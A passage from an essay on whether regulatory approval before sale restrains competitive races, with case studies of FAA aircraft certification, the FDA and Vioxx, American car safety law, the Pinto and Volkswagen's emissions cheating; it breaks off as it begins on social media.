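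The FAA slowed Boeing's 777X before the 2020 law could have had much effect. In May 2021 it refused to begin the flights on which its own pilots assess an aircraft, citing incomplete data and an incident in which the nose had moved without a command from the pilot. It allowed the first of those flights in July 2024. Boeing's chief executive blamed more recent delays on the pending approval of the aircraft's engines, which GE Aerospace makes, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* on the German site airliners.de. Emirates, the largest customer, does not expect its first 777X until the end of 2027, according to the same site's *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* describes certification as heading for yet another delay.

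Certification did not cause all of this lost time. Boeing also had a strike, supply problems and a long grounding, and an engine that wears out too soon would put off airlines even without a regulator. The FAA also restricted Boeing's factories. After the Alaska Airlines accident, it limited 737 production to 38 a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. A year later, BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026) reported that Boeing was struggling to reach 47 a month because it could not make wings fast enough.

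### Electric air taxis

The American start-ups Joby and Archer are racing to sell short flights in small electric aircraft that take off vertically. Both told investors in 2021 that they expected to carry passengers in 2024, and neither did. Joby had applied for certification in 2018, but the FAA did not publish the final safety criteria for its aircraft until March 2024. It published Archer's in May.

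Some of this delay came from the FAA's uncertainty. The agency had planned to treat these aircraft as small airplanes with special conditions, then decided in 2022 to put them in a separate category, which required new criteria for the aircraft and new rules for pilots. The criteria deal with real hazards, such as a battery fire or the loss of power during a vertical landing. But waiting for a regulator to choose a category doesn't lead a company to do extra safety work, so not all of the six years from Joby's application to its planned launch can count as restraint.

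Companies have also competed to launch in places where permission might come sooner, since the FAA can keep an aircraft out of passenger service only in the United States. Joby and Archer both made plans to begin in the United Arab Emirates, and China certified EHang's pilotless two-seater in October 2023. In 2025 the US government created a pilot program for limited operations before full certification.

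### What accident rates can show

Airline travel has become much safer. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the worldwide risk that a passenger boarding a flight would die in an accident or attack.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
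| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell about 39-fold, even though the last period includes both MAX crashes. Regulators required certification throughout, so the existence of the requirement can't explain the change. Stricter standards probably explain some of it, as do better equipment and pilot training. The makers would have adopted some of these improvements anyway, and regulators made others compulsory only after an accident.

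Differences between countries suggest that safety depends a great deal on how airlines operate. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was 36.5 times that in the safest group from 2018 to 2022. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same certified Boeing and Airbus models, so design approval can't account for most of the gap.

Comparing aircraft types is also difficult because fatal crashes are so rare. The 737 MAX had two in roughly half a million flights before its grounding, or about four per million, around twenty times the rate of the previous generation of 737. The difference is alarming, but it rests on two crashes with the same cause, and one fewer would have halved the MAX's rate.

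All large jets flown by airlines are certified, so the closest thing to an uncertified comparison group is small aircraft that hobbyists build themselves. The National Transportation Safety Board found that these made up nearly 10% of American private and other non-airline aircraft in 2011 but had 21% of the fatal accidents. That is about 2.4 times as many fatal accidents per aircraft as in the rest of that fleet. The lack of certification may be part of the reason, but amateur builders are also less experienced than manufacturers, and many accidents happen while an owner is still learning to fly an unfamiliar aircraft.

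## Did drug approval restrain the race that produced Vioxx?

Before approving Vioxx, the FDA required Merck to test it on thousands of people, but it did not require a trial that could show whether the drug caused heart attacks. The trials that revealed the danger finished after Vioxx was on sale, when the FDA had much less power over Merck.

### The race with Celebrex

Ibuprofen, naproxen and similar painkillers work by blocking an enzyme called cyclooxygenase. One form of it, COX-2, increases with inflammation, while another, COX-1, helps protect the stomach. The older drugs block both, so people who take them for years risk bleeding ulcers. In the 1990s drug companies tried to develop pills that would block only COX-2 and spare the stomach. *Natural anti-inflammatory agents for pain relief*, a medical review, estimates that within a few years 15 to 20 million Americans were taking these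 drugs long term.

Celebrex, which Searle developed and sold together with Pfizer, won approval first, in December 1998. The FDA received Merck's application for Vioxx on 23 November 1998 and approved it 178 days later, on 20 May 1999, three days before the six-month deadline for priority drugs. The FDA's approval letter lists more than 100 submissions from Merck during the review, the last dated the day before approval.

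Vioxx was therefore one of the drugs approved near the deadline, whose safety record Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn questioned. But the deadline probably made little difference to Vioxx. A standard review would have ended in the second half of 1999, before the first large trial to show a heart risk finished in March 2000.

The companies competed mainly over which pill was gentler on the stomach, and the FDA did restrain them on this. Its letter warned Merck that claiming fewer serious stomach problems than other painkillers would be misleading without adequate trials. Vioxx also had to carry the same stomach warning as the older drugs. Merck had started a trial of about 8,000 patients, VIGOR, in January 1999, and it sent the results to the FDA in June 2000. Li's *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee* describes the submission as a request to change the label on stomach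 safety. Because the FDA controlled what Merck could claim, the company had a commercial reason to run the trial that exposed the heart risk.

### What the approval trials could show

The trials behind the application measured pain relief, and some used a camera to look for ulcers. About 5,000 patients took Vioxx in these trials. Merck also counted serious events caused by blood clots, such as heart attacks and strokes. Its later briefing to the FDA's advisers, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), gives the results from eight trials in arthritis patients.

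Such trials can miss a serious danger. Suppose 2,500 people take a drug for three months, 2,500 others take a placebo, and the background risk of a heart attack is 0.5% a year. The placebo group should have about three heart attacks (2,500 × 0.25 × 0.005 = 3.1). If the drug doubles the risk, the drug group should have about six. But even if the drug were harmless, that group would have six or more about one time in ten, so nobody could be confident that the drug was to blame.

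If the drug then goes on sale and a million people take it for two years each, the same doubling of the heart attack rate adds 10,000 heart attacks (2,000,000 patient-years × 0.005 extra heart attacks per patient-year).

The real comparison with placebo was even weaker, because so few patients took the placebo. In the trials, 2,253 people took Vioxx and 711 took placebo, for an average of under three months each. Fourteen people on Vioxx and four on placebo had a clot-related event. After adjusting for time in the trials, the relative risk was 1.06, where 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.23, so the data were compatible with Vioxx tripling the risk or cutting it by two-thirds. Only five of the 18 events were heart attacks.

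To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubled risk, a trial needs roughly 65 events in total. At the approval trials' placebo rate of 2.6 events per 100 patient-years, that would take about 1,700 patient-years, split evenly between the two groups. At the lower rate in a later placebo-controlled trial, it would take about 5,600. Merck had 672 patient-years, less than a quarter of them on placebo.

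Merck had more data comparing Vioxx with older painkillers, which showed a relative risk of 0.92, with an upper limit of 1.67. This was fairly good evidence that Vioxx was not twice as dangerous as those drugs over about six months. It was reassuring only if the older drugs were safe for the heart, which nobody had established. Jenkins and Seligman (2005), in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, later concluded on the FDA's behalf that the whole class, apart from aspirin, should carry a warning about heart risk.

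Unlike the Comet's designers, Merck and the FDA knew about the possible danger beforehand. Research for the application had found that Vioxx reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, which discourages clots. Merck reported this to the FDA and, in 1998, set up panels of outside doctors to examine suspected clots in its later trials. FDA reviewers thought there were too few events to support meaningful conclusions and said more studies were needed, according to Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*. Yet in its approval letter, the FDA asked Merck for studies in children but not for any on heart attacks.

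David Graham, the FDA safety officer whose estimate of the harm appeared earlier, told the Senate that one Merck study before approval had found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). In a short study, a handful of events can produce a ratio like that, so it was a reason to investigate rather than proof of harm.

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

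VIGOR gave 4,047 people with rheumatoid arthritis 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and gave 4,029 others naproxen. Half the patients stayed in the trial for nine months or more. Those on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems, as Merck had hoped. But about 0.5% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

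The table compares VIGOR with the approval trials and with APPROVe, which ended in 2004. The figures for VIGOR and APPROVe come partly from *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*. The trials defined heart and clotting events slightly differently.

| Trial | Vioxx compared with | Patients (Vioxx / comparison) | Length of treatment | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
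| Approval trials | Placebo | 2,253 / 711 | Under 3 months on average | 1.06 (0.34–3.23) |
| Approval trials | Older painkillers | 3,357 / 1,564 | About 6 months on average | 0.92 (0.50–1.67) |
| VIGOR | Naproxen | 4,047 / 4,029 | Median of 9 months | 2.37 (1.39–4.06) |
| APPROVe | Placebo | 1,287 / 1,299 | Up to 3 years | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |

VIGOR had no placebo group, because patients with rheumatoid arthritis could not reasonably go without pain relief for months. Patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on naproxen, so either Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favored the second explanation.

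That explanation had some support, since naproxen affects clotting somewhat as aspirin does, and Merck's placebo-controlled trials in Alzheimer's patients had not shown a clear excess of heart attacks. But if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Vioxx more likely caused at least part of the difference.

Merck also had other data that pointed the same way. Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 of the company's placebo-controlled trials, including unpublished ones. In the 21 trials that had finished by December 2000, the pooled risk was already higher on Vioxx than on placebo, though not yet by enough to rule out chance (Medical Xpress, 2009).

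The publication of VIGOR in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 caused a separate dispute. The article attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen. The cardiologist Eric Topol complained in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that the article's heart data were incomplete. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an "expression of concern" because the article had left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients. The researchers replied that these had happened after the cutoff date for counting heart problems. That cutoff was earlier than the one for stomach problems, so the article counted Vioxx's benefits for longer than its harms.

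The makers of Celebrex also published selectively. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes an article that used six months of data to show that Celebrex caused fewer ulcers, although its authors already had twelve months of data showing no advantage. As in the two-firm example, a company can play down a bad result more easily than it can skip a trial. The FDA had the full results of VIGOR, but doctors depended on the published version.

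### From the first warning to the withdrawal

Merck submitted the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, and the agency consulted its advisers in February 2001, but the heart findings were not added to the Vioxx label until April 2002. The delay was partly because the FDA could threaten to take a drug off the market but could not order a company to reword a label, so it had to negotiate. The new text appeared under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings". Graham testified that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

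At the same time, the FDA approved Vioxx for a new use, rheumatoid arthritis. Officials had the VIGOR results and could have refused. They evidently thought the heart risk was acceptable at the lower dose.

No company or agency ran a trial designed mainly to settle the question. Sandra Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate that the answer came from the agency's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". But by her own account, Merck had started the trials to find new uses for Vioxx. The FDA's part was to insist on careful monitoring of heart problems and on seeing the data. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged the agency to ask for further safety trials and that it did not.

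The APPROVe trial tested whether 25 mg of Vioxx a day would prevent polyps in the colon. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clots, against 26 on placebo. Because the comparison was with placebo, the difference could not be attributed to a protective effect of naproxen, as it had been in an earlier trial. The trial's safety board halted it. Merck told the FDA on 28 September 2004 that it would stop selling Vioxx and announced the withdrawal two days later.

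### How many people Vioxx harmed

At the rates found in APPROVe, the two million patient-years on Vioxx in the earlier illustration would add about 14,400 clot-related events instead of 10,000. Actual use was far greater, but estimates of the total harm vary widely.

Graham's study used the records of 1.39 million members of the health plan Kaiser Permanente. Of these, 26,748 had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with Celebrex, the high dose multiplied the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death by 3.7 and the low dose by 1.5. From this, the study estimated nearly 28,000 extra cases in the United States, a figure Graham called extremely conservative. The range of about 88,000 to 140,000 mentioned earlier comes from applying the higher risks seen in VIGOR and APPROVe.

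The lower figure may be too low because it compares Vioxx with Celebrex, which appears to raise the risk as well. The higher range may be too high because VIGOR used a double dose and APPROVe treated people for up to three years, longer than many ordinary patients took the drug. In 2005 Jenkins and Seligman concluded that nobody could reliably estimate the added risk for any of these drugs.

Newer data have not settled the matter. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, analyzed British patient records in two ways. Comparing patients with one another gave an 18% increase in risk, while comparing the same patients at different times gave 83%. They also mention a potential worldwide total of 1.3 million extra cases, but that figure applies the excess in APPROVe to all 80 million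 people who ever took Vioxx, including those who took it briefly. It is reasonable to conclude that there were tens of thousands of extra American cases, but not to give a more precise number.

### What a stricter gate would have changed

Trials that were too small, a company that resisted the evidence, and a regulator that was weak once the drug was on sale all contributed to the Vioxx disaster. A stricter approval requirement would mainly have addressed the small trials.

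The FDA could have required the VIGOR results before approving Vioxx. Merck submitted them in June 2000, so even with a six-month review the drug would have reached the market about a year and a half later than it did. During that time, some patients would have had bleeding ulcers that Vioxx could have prevented. Vioxx was the only drug of its type that had been shown to reduce serious stomach bleeding, and only in comparison with naproxen.

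It's less clear that the FDA would have refused. It approved Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis in 2002, which suggests that it might have accepted the drug at a lower dose with a warning. A long placebo-controlled trial would have given a clearer answer. Merck said that the risk in APPROVe appeared only after 18 months. If so, even a one-year trial would have been too short. But in VIGOR the two groups began to diverge after about two months, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a higher risk in people who had taken Vioxx continuously for more than three months.

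Merck's resistance is harder to address through approval, because most of it came after the company had permission to sell. Documents that Merck gave a House committee describe how it trained its sales staff to overcome doctors' worries about heart risks. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*, which discusses the company's internal papers, argues that companies can't be trusted to police themselves when so much money is at stake. If the questions about VIGOR had come up before approval, the same commercial motive would have worked partly in the public's favor, since Merck could not have earned anything until it satisfied the FDA. Because the drug was already approved, Merck could keep selling it while the doubts remained unresolved.

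The regulator was weak partly because of how it was organized. Graham told the Senate that the office that had approved Vioxx was also responsible for acting against it, and that his own Office of Drug Safety had no power to act alone. He also objected that the FDA usually approved a drug only if there was at least a 95% probability that it worked, but then treated the drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. In August 2004 the FDA approved Vioxx for children with arthritis. Graham said that at a meeting on 22 September, eight days before Merck withdrew the drug, none of the senior managers present thought there was a safety problem to deal with.

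Kweder said that managers had raised legitimate questions about Graham's methods and that he had softened his conclusions voluntarily. Both witnesses had a stake in the argument. But the FDA's record supports Graham's broader point, because the agency had known about VIGOR for more than four years when the company, not the regulator, ended sales.

### The 2007 drug safety law

Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which President Bush signed on 27 September 2007. It gave the FDA several powers over drugs already on sale:

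- The FDA can order a company to carry out further studies or trials when it learns of a possible serious risk.
- It can order changes to safety information on a label, with deadlines for the company's response.
- It can require a plan to control a drug's risks, for example by limiting who may prescribe it.
- It can fine companies that disobey, by up to $250,000 for a single violation and up to $10 million for one that continues.

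The law also required companies to post the results of many trials publicly, and it required the FDA to build a system by 2012 that could search the health records of at least 100 million patients.

With these powers, the FDA could have ordered a trial of Vioxx's heart risks in 2001 and changed the label without long negotiations. Searching health records might also have helped. In the British data, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a signal within two years of launch by comparing patients with their own earlier records, and within three years by comparing patients with one another. But they knew what they were looking for, and the first method can make growing use of a new drug look like harm.

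The new powers still depend on officials believing there is a problem, and for most of Vioxx's time on the market they did not. The fines are also small compared with what a successful drug earns, which for Vioxx was about $2.5 billion in 2003. And companies often leave promised research unfinished once a drug is approved.

### Arcoxia, the drug the FDA refused

Merck applied in December 2003 to sell another COX-2 inhibitor, Arcoxia (etoricoxib), which would have competed with Celebrex. The FDA was still reviewing it when Vioxx came off the market. By 2007 Arcoxia was on sale in 63 countries. According to Medical Xpress' *FDA pans Merck's new pain pill* (2007), Arcoxia had caused nearly three times as many heart attacks, strokes and deaths as naproxen, and Graham warned the FDA's advisers of a potential "public health disaster".

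Patient Care's *FDA Says No to New Cox-2 Inhibitor* reports that the advisers voted 20 to 1 against approval. On 27 April 2007, Merck (2007) announced that the FDA had refused to approve the drug and wanted more evidence that its benefits outweighed its risks. The refusal kept Merck from selling a drug in the United States that it was already selling elsewhere, which is clear evidence that approval can hold back a competitor.

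It is weaker evidence that the FDA would have stopped Vioxx in 1999. By 2007 the advisers had results from several large trials, and the Vioxx disaster was recent. As with thalidomide, Americans were protected partly because other patients had already been harmed, although this time many of those patients were American.

The refusal may also have kept a useful option from some patients. In a trial of about 7,100 people lasting up to 16 months, patients on Arcoxia had serious heart problems at almost the same rate as those on diclofenac, an older painkiller. Diclofenac stayed on sale in the United States, as did Celebrex, although one long trial had found two to three times as much heart risk with Celebrex as with placebo. The FDA required stronger warnings for both. Merck had to show that Arcoxia was worth its risks before selling it, while the makers of the other two drugs could keep selling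 them unless the FDA built a case for their removal.

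## American cars before and after the 1966 safety law

Cars show that binding standards can make a competitive industry safer without approval before sale. After 1966 every company had to fit the same basic safety equipment, so none lost customers by being the only one to pay for it. The standards did little about dangers the regulator had not yet written tests for, and approval based on the same tests would have missed most of those too.

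### Competition before 1966

In the 1950s American carmakers competed mainly on styling and horsepower. *Seat Belts* (Ronan 1979), a history written for the federal government, reports that the most powerful standard Ford went from 130 horsepower in 1954 to 200 in 1956. This was a weaker race than the one between the DC-10 and the L-1011, because no company could win the whole market by arriving first. But a company that spent money on safety while its rivals spent it on engines risked losing sales, so it had a similar reason to hold back on safety.

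The companies had information about the risks by 1955. Researchers at Cornell University had found that being thrown from a car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, and the American Medical Association had asked carmakers to consider fitting seat belts. An industry committee chaired by General Motors' safety engineer still concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving". Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the industry never published it.

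The carmakers' association also opposed an attempt to set a common standard for belts, saying that another group of engineers was already working on one. Even buyers willing to pay for safety could not tell which belts would hold. When the consumer group Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed, including belts sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

### Ford's safety campaign

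Ford tried to sell safety with its 1956 models, which had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to absorb the force of a crash, with seat belts and padding as options. It set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget for safety. But Chevrolet, GM's largest brand, pulled ahead in sales, and in late January 1956 Ford's managers ordered a return to performance and styling. Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline* repeats a remark by Henry Ford II about Robert McNamara, the executive behind the campaign: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell, according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a catalog entry from The Henry Ford museum.

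The sales figures don't support that conclusion. Ronan reports that Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Ford's sales fell by 25.5%, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. The Mac's Motor City Garage article *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* also finds little evidence that the campaign drove customers away.

Demand for seat belts surprised Ford, which suddenly wanted 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. Of its customers, 45% ordered padding and between 11% and 14%, depending on the count, ordered belts. That was a strong start for a new option, but most buyers still went without belts.

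Competition briefly worked in favor of safety. GM had said it would not offer seat belts, but it began offering them in late 1955, after Ford's safety campaign started. GM objected to the campaign, arguing that talk of crashes made driving less attractive and hurt everyone's sales. Airlines later made much the same complaint about Airbus's safety advertisement, although every aircraft they flew had already passed certification.

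Ford could have made seat belts standard, but five belts would have cost about $25 a car, or $37.5 million a year, with no assurance that GM would follow. A legal requirement would have removed that risk. Ronan estimates that the ten-year delay in adopting belts led to 200,000 deaths. That is probably far too high, because the figure depends on people wearing them, and millions of Americans did not wear the belts in their cars until states required it in the 1980s.

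### The Corvair

The first chapter of Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a small rear-engined car. The early Corvair had swing axles, which let the outer rear wheel tuck under the car in a fast turn. Nader argued that this made drivers lose control and that GM had known about the danger. Curbside Classic's *1960-1963 Chevrolet Corvair* quotes Nader's account of Maurice Olley, a GM engineer who in 1953 had called rear-engined cars with such axles "a poor bargain". Chevrolet offered a better suspension as an option for 1962 and improved the standard one for 1964.

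In 1970 Nader asked the government to investigate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the 1966 law, compared a 1963 Corvair with five other cars, including a Ford Falcon and a Volkswagen Beetle. NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) found no abnormal risk of losing control or rolling over. The Corvair did begin to turn more sharply than the driver intended when the sideways force reached 0.4 to 0.5 g (40% to 50% of the force of gravity), but GM's research suggested that drivers rarely exceed about 0.3 g, even when swerving around an obstacle. Nader called the study a whitewash, according to *This Day In History*.

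NHTSA's tests may have hidden the Corvair's tendency to lose grip suddenly. Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair* points out that the agency loaded every car to its maximum weight, which changed the angle of the Corvair's rear wheels. In 1960 the racing driver Jerry Titus had found that putting almost 200 pounds of sandbags behind the driver stopped the sudden loss of grip. NHTSA's result is therefore reasonable evidence about a fully loaded Corvair but weak evidence about one carrying only its driver.

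An approval requirement probably would not have kept the Corvair off the market in 1960. Even in 1972 there was no federal standard for handling, and researchers didn't agree on how to test it. Like the Comet's examiners, a regulator would have had no test for the relevant danger. The difference is that GM could have told the regulator about Olley's warning.

### What the 1966 law required

GM hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president apologized to him at a Senate hearing in March 1966. The scandal helped the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* pass that September. The act required the government to issue its first standards by 31 January 1967 and to state them in objective terms. Each new car must carry a permanent label on which its maker certifies that it complies.

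Makers have a lot of freedom in how they reach that judgment. In a notice about self-driving cars, NHTSA (2020) says that a maker may rely on simulations or engineering analysis instead of running the tests that the agency uses for its own checks. A maker may also certify a car that NHTSA can't test by its usual procedure, such as one without a steering wheel, which the agency's steering machine needs to turn.

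At first, a company that broke the law owed up to $1,000 per car, but no more than $400,000 for a related series of violations. That maximum comes to 24 cents for each of the 1.67 million cars that Ford sold in 1956. As in the two-firm example, a fine that doesn't grow with the prize does little to deter a large company.

Under the law's stronger provisions, a court could stop the sale of cars that did not meet a standard, and injured people could still sue a manufacturer even if its car met the standard. Companies also had to notify owners of safety defects, but they did not have to repair them for free until U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) required it.

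### Did the law reduce deaths?

Deaths per mile were falling long before the law, from about 15 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1930 to about 5 in 1960. The rate then rose to 5.5 in 1966 and fell to about 3.4 by 1975. Most of the fall between 1965 and 1975 had causes other than the law, although the timing makes the law look immediately successful.

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 2015) separated the effect of safer vehicles from that of everything else. The table shows the risk of death per mile for people in cars and light trucks, with 1960 set at 100.

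| Year | Risk due to vehicle design and belt use | Risk due to everything else | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1983 | 87 | 51 | 44 |
| 2012 | 44 | 43 | 19 |

Until 1983, most of the improvement happened because the large generation born after World War II grew out of its most dangerous driving years, new interstate highways opened, and Congress lowered the speed limit. Safer cars made a difference more slowly because older cars stayed on the road for years. After 1983, safer cars accounted for most of the improvement, helped by state laws requiring people to wear seat belts.

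Kahane estimated the lives saved by combining the measured effects of individual technologies. Of 1,000 drivers killed in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 technology, energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121. Lap-and-shoulder belts would have saved 369 of the remaining 879, and air bags another 129. Similar calculations for other crashes and technologies give a total of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012.

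The law did not produce all of the benefits of safety equipment, since companies fitted some of it before it was compulsory. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63% of the net benefits to federal requirements and 37% to voluntary features. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* reports benefits of $17.3 trillion from 1968 to 2019, but that total includes the voluntary features. The compulsory features alone produced benefits of $10.9 trillion and cost $586 billion. NHTSA was evaluating its own work, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if it had overestimated the benefits tenfold.

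### Did drivers cancel out the gains?

The economist Sam Peltzman, whose study of drug regulation appeared earlier, argued that safer cars encourage riskier driving. Suppose new equipment cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20%, but riskier driving causes 25% more crashes. The number of drivers killed stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), while pedestrians, whom the equipment does not protect, die 25% more often.

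Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) found evidence that drivers took somewhat more risks after the law. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* summarizes his 1975 work as finding no reduction in total deaths. Kahane's method could largely miss an increase in risk-taking, because it mostly measures how well equipment protects people in a crash. It would count extra crashes caused by riskier driving under "everything else".

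Later researchers mostly rejected Peltzman's result. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) argued that Peltzman had used the wrong death rates. After separating cars from motorcycles, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths among car occupants without affecting pedestrians. In *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, Graham and Garber (1984) showed that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model altered its result considerably, and estimated that standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) used better data and found little or no sign of riskier driving.

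*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving in response to the safety rules, but much less than was needed to cancel the gains. Drivers most likely offset a small part of the added safety.

The traffic researcher Leonard Evans raises a different objection on the website Science Serving Society. Canadian road deaths fell by 50% over a period in which American deaths fell by 16%, although people in both countries drove similar cars. This is good evidence that other policies matter a great deal, but it provides little evidence about the effect of car standards, since both countries benefited from safer cars.

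### The Pinto and the move to recalls

Ford developed the Pinto quickly to compete with small imported cars and put it on sale in 1970. Its fuel tank was behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could puncture it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court described evidence that the tank had failed in Ford's crash tests at about 20 miles per hour. Changes costing about $15 a car would have protected the tank at more than 30 miles per hour.

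Ford could truthfully certify the Pinto because the federal fuel-system standard at the time covered only frontal crashes. A rear-impact test did not apply until the 1977 models. In 1978, after NHTSA had linked the Pinto's fuel tank to 27 deaths, Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars. The car's safety record was somewhat better than its reputation. The law professor Gary Schwartz calculated in 1991 that the Pinto had only its proportional share of fatal crashes involving fire, though more than its share of those that began with a rear impact.

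A regulator that relied on the frontal test alone would have approved the Pinto. One with the FAA's broader power to refuse any unsafe feature might have rejected it, but only if Ford had to submit its test results. Under self-certification, nobody in government had to review those results before customers bought the car.

*The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how NHTSA turned from writing standards to ordering recalls. Courts demanded detailed technical justification for new standards. In 1972, for example, a court held up a rule on air bags and automatic belts because NHTSA had not specified the test dummy objectively enough. Recalls were easier to defend because the agency could point to a defect in a car already on the road.

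Recalls are a poor way to restrain a race because they affect one company at a time, while a standard binds every company from the same date. Some owners also never bring in their recalled cars for repair.

### Approval of car types in Europe

In the European Union, a company needs approval for each type of car before selling it. A national authority grants the approval after an authorized testing body has run or witnessed the tests, and it is valid throughout the Union. If approval before sale made a large difference to crash safety, European cars should protect people better than American cars in similar crashes.

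Carol Flannagan and colleagues compared European and American cars in a 2018 study. European cars appeared to carry a lower risk of serious injury in frontal and side collisions, while American cars did better in rollovers. If pre-market approval had a large effect of its own, European cars would probably have done better in rollovers too. Differences in the standards and the vehicles more likely explain the results. The comparison can't rule out a modest benefit from approval, especially since many companies design cars for both markets.

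### Volkswagen's emissions tests

The United States requires approval for a car's emissions but not for its crash safety. Under the Clean Air Act, a company can't sell a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified that it meets pollution limits. The company does much of the testing itself, and the EPA checks some of the results.

Volkswagen obtained these certificates for its diesel cars by cheating. Software in the cars detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, which let Volkswagen avoid the compromises in cost and performance that compliance would have required. The company sold about half a million such cars in America and about 11 million worldwide, including many that had passed European approval.

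Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in tests for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. In 2013 they used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. The two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and updated its software, but California's regulators found that the cars still polluted too much.

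American emissions certificates cover only one model year, so Volkswagen needed new approval for its 2016 diesels. When the EPA and California refused to grant it without an explanation from Volkswagen, the company confessed to cheating. Regulators had missed the cheating at the first approval, but they could still withhold the next one. The FDA had no such leverage over Merck once Vioxx was on sale, nor did the FAA over Boeing once the 737 MAX was flying. European regulators later added road tests, which are harder for software to recognize than a fixed laboratory routine.

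### When standards are enough

American carmakers kept competing on power and styling after 1966, but they could no longer save money by leaving out a collapsible steering column. Standards could limit this kind of cost-cutting because engineers understood the danger, the regulator could buy an ordinary car and test it, and a company whose car failed the test could repair most of the cars it had sold.

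The case for approval is stronger when a product can do great harm before anyone can recall it. Even then, the Pinto and Volkswagen diesel cases suggest that the regulator needs to see the company's test results and run some tests the company can't predict.

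## Social media without approval before release

Social media companies constantly run experiments on their users, but no American agency can make them test for harm before a launch. A review of the original Facebook would probably have found little, since few people used it and the product later changed greatly. Reviewers of later changes would have had more evidence, because the company had already run some of the relevant experiments.

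### Competing for attention

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned 98% of its $116.6 billion revenue in 2022 from advertising, so it makes more money when people spend longer in its apps. People also join the network their friends use, which helps the network that is ahead. But being first was not decisive, since Facebook overtook the older Myspace and TikTok entered the American market only in 2018. Speed mattered more for copying a rival's popular feature before users left than for launching first.

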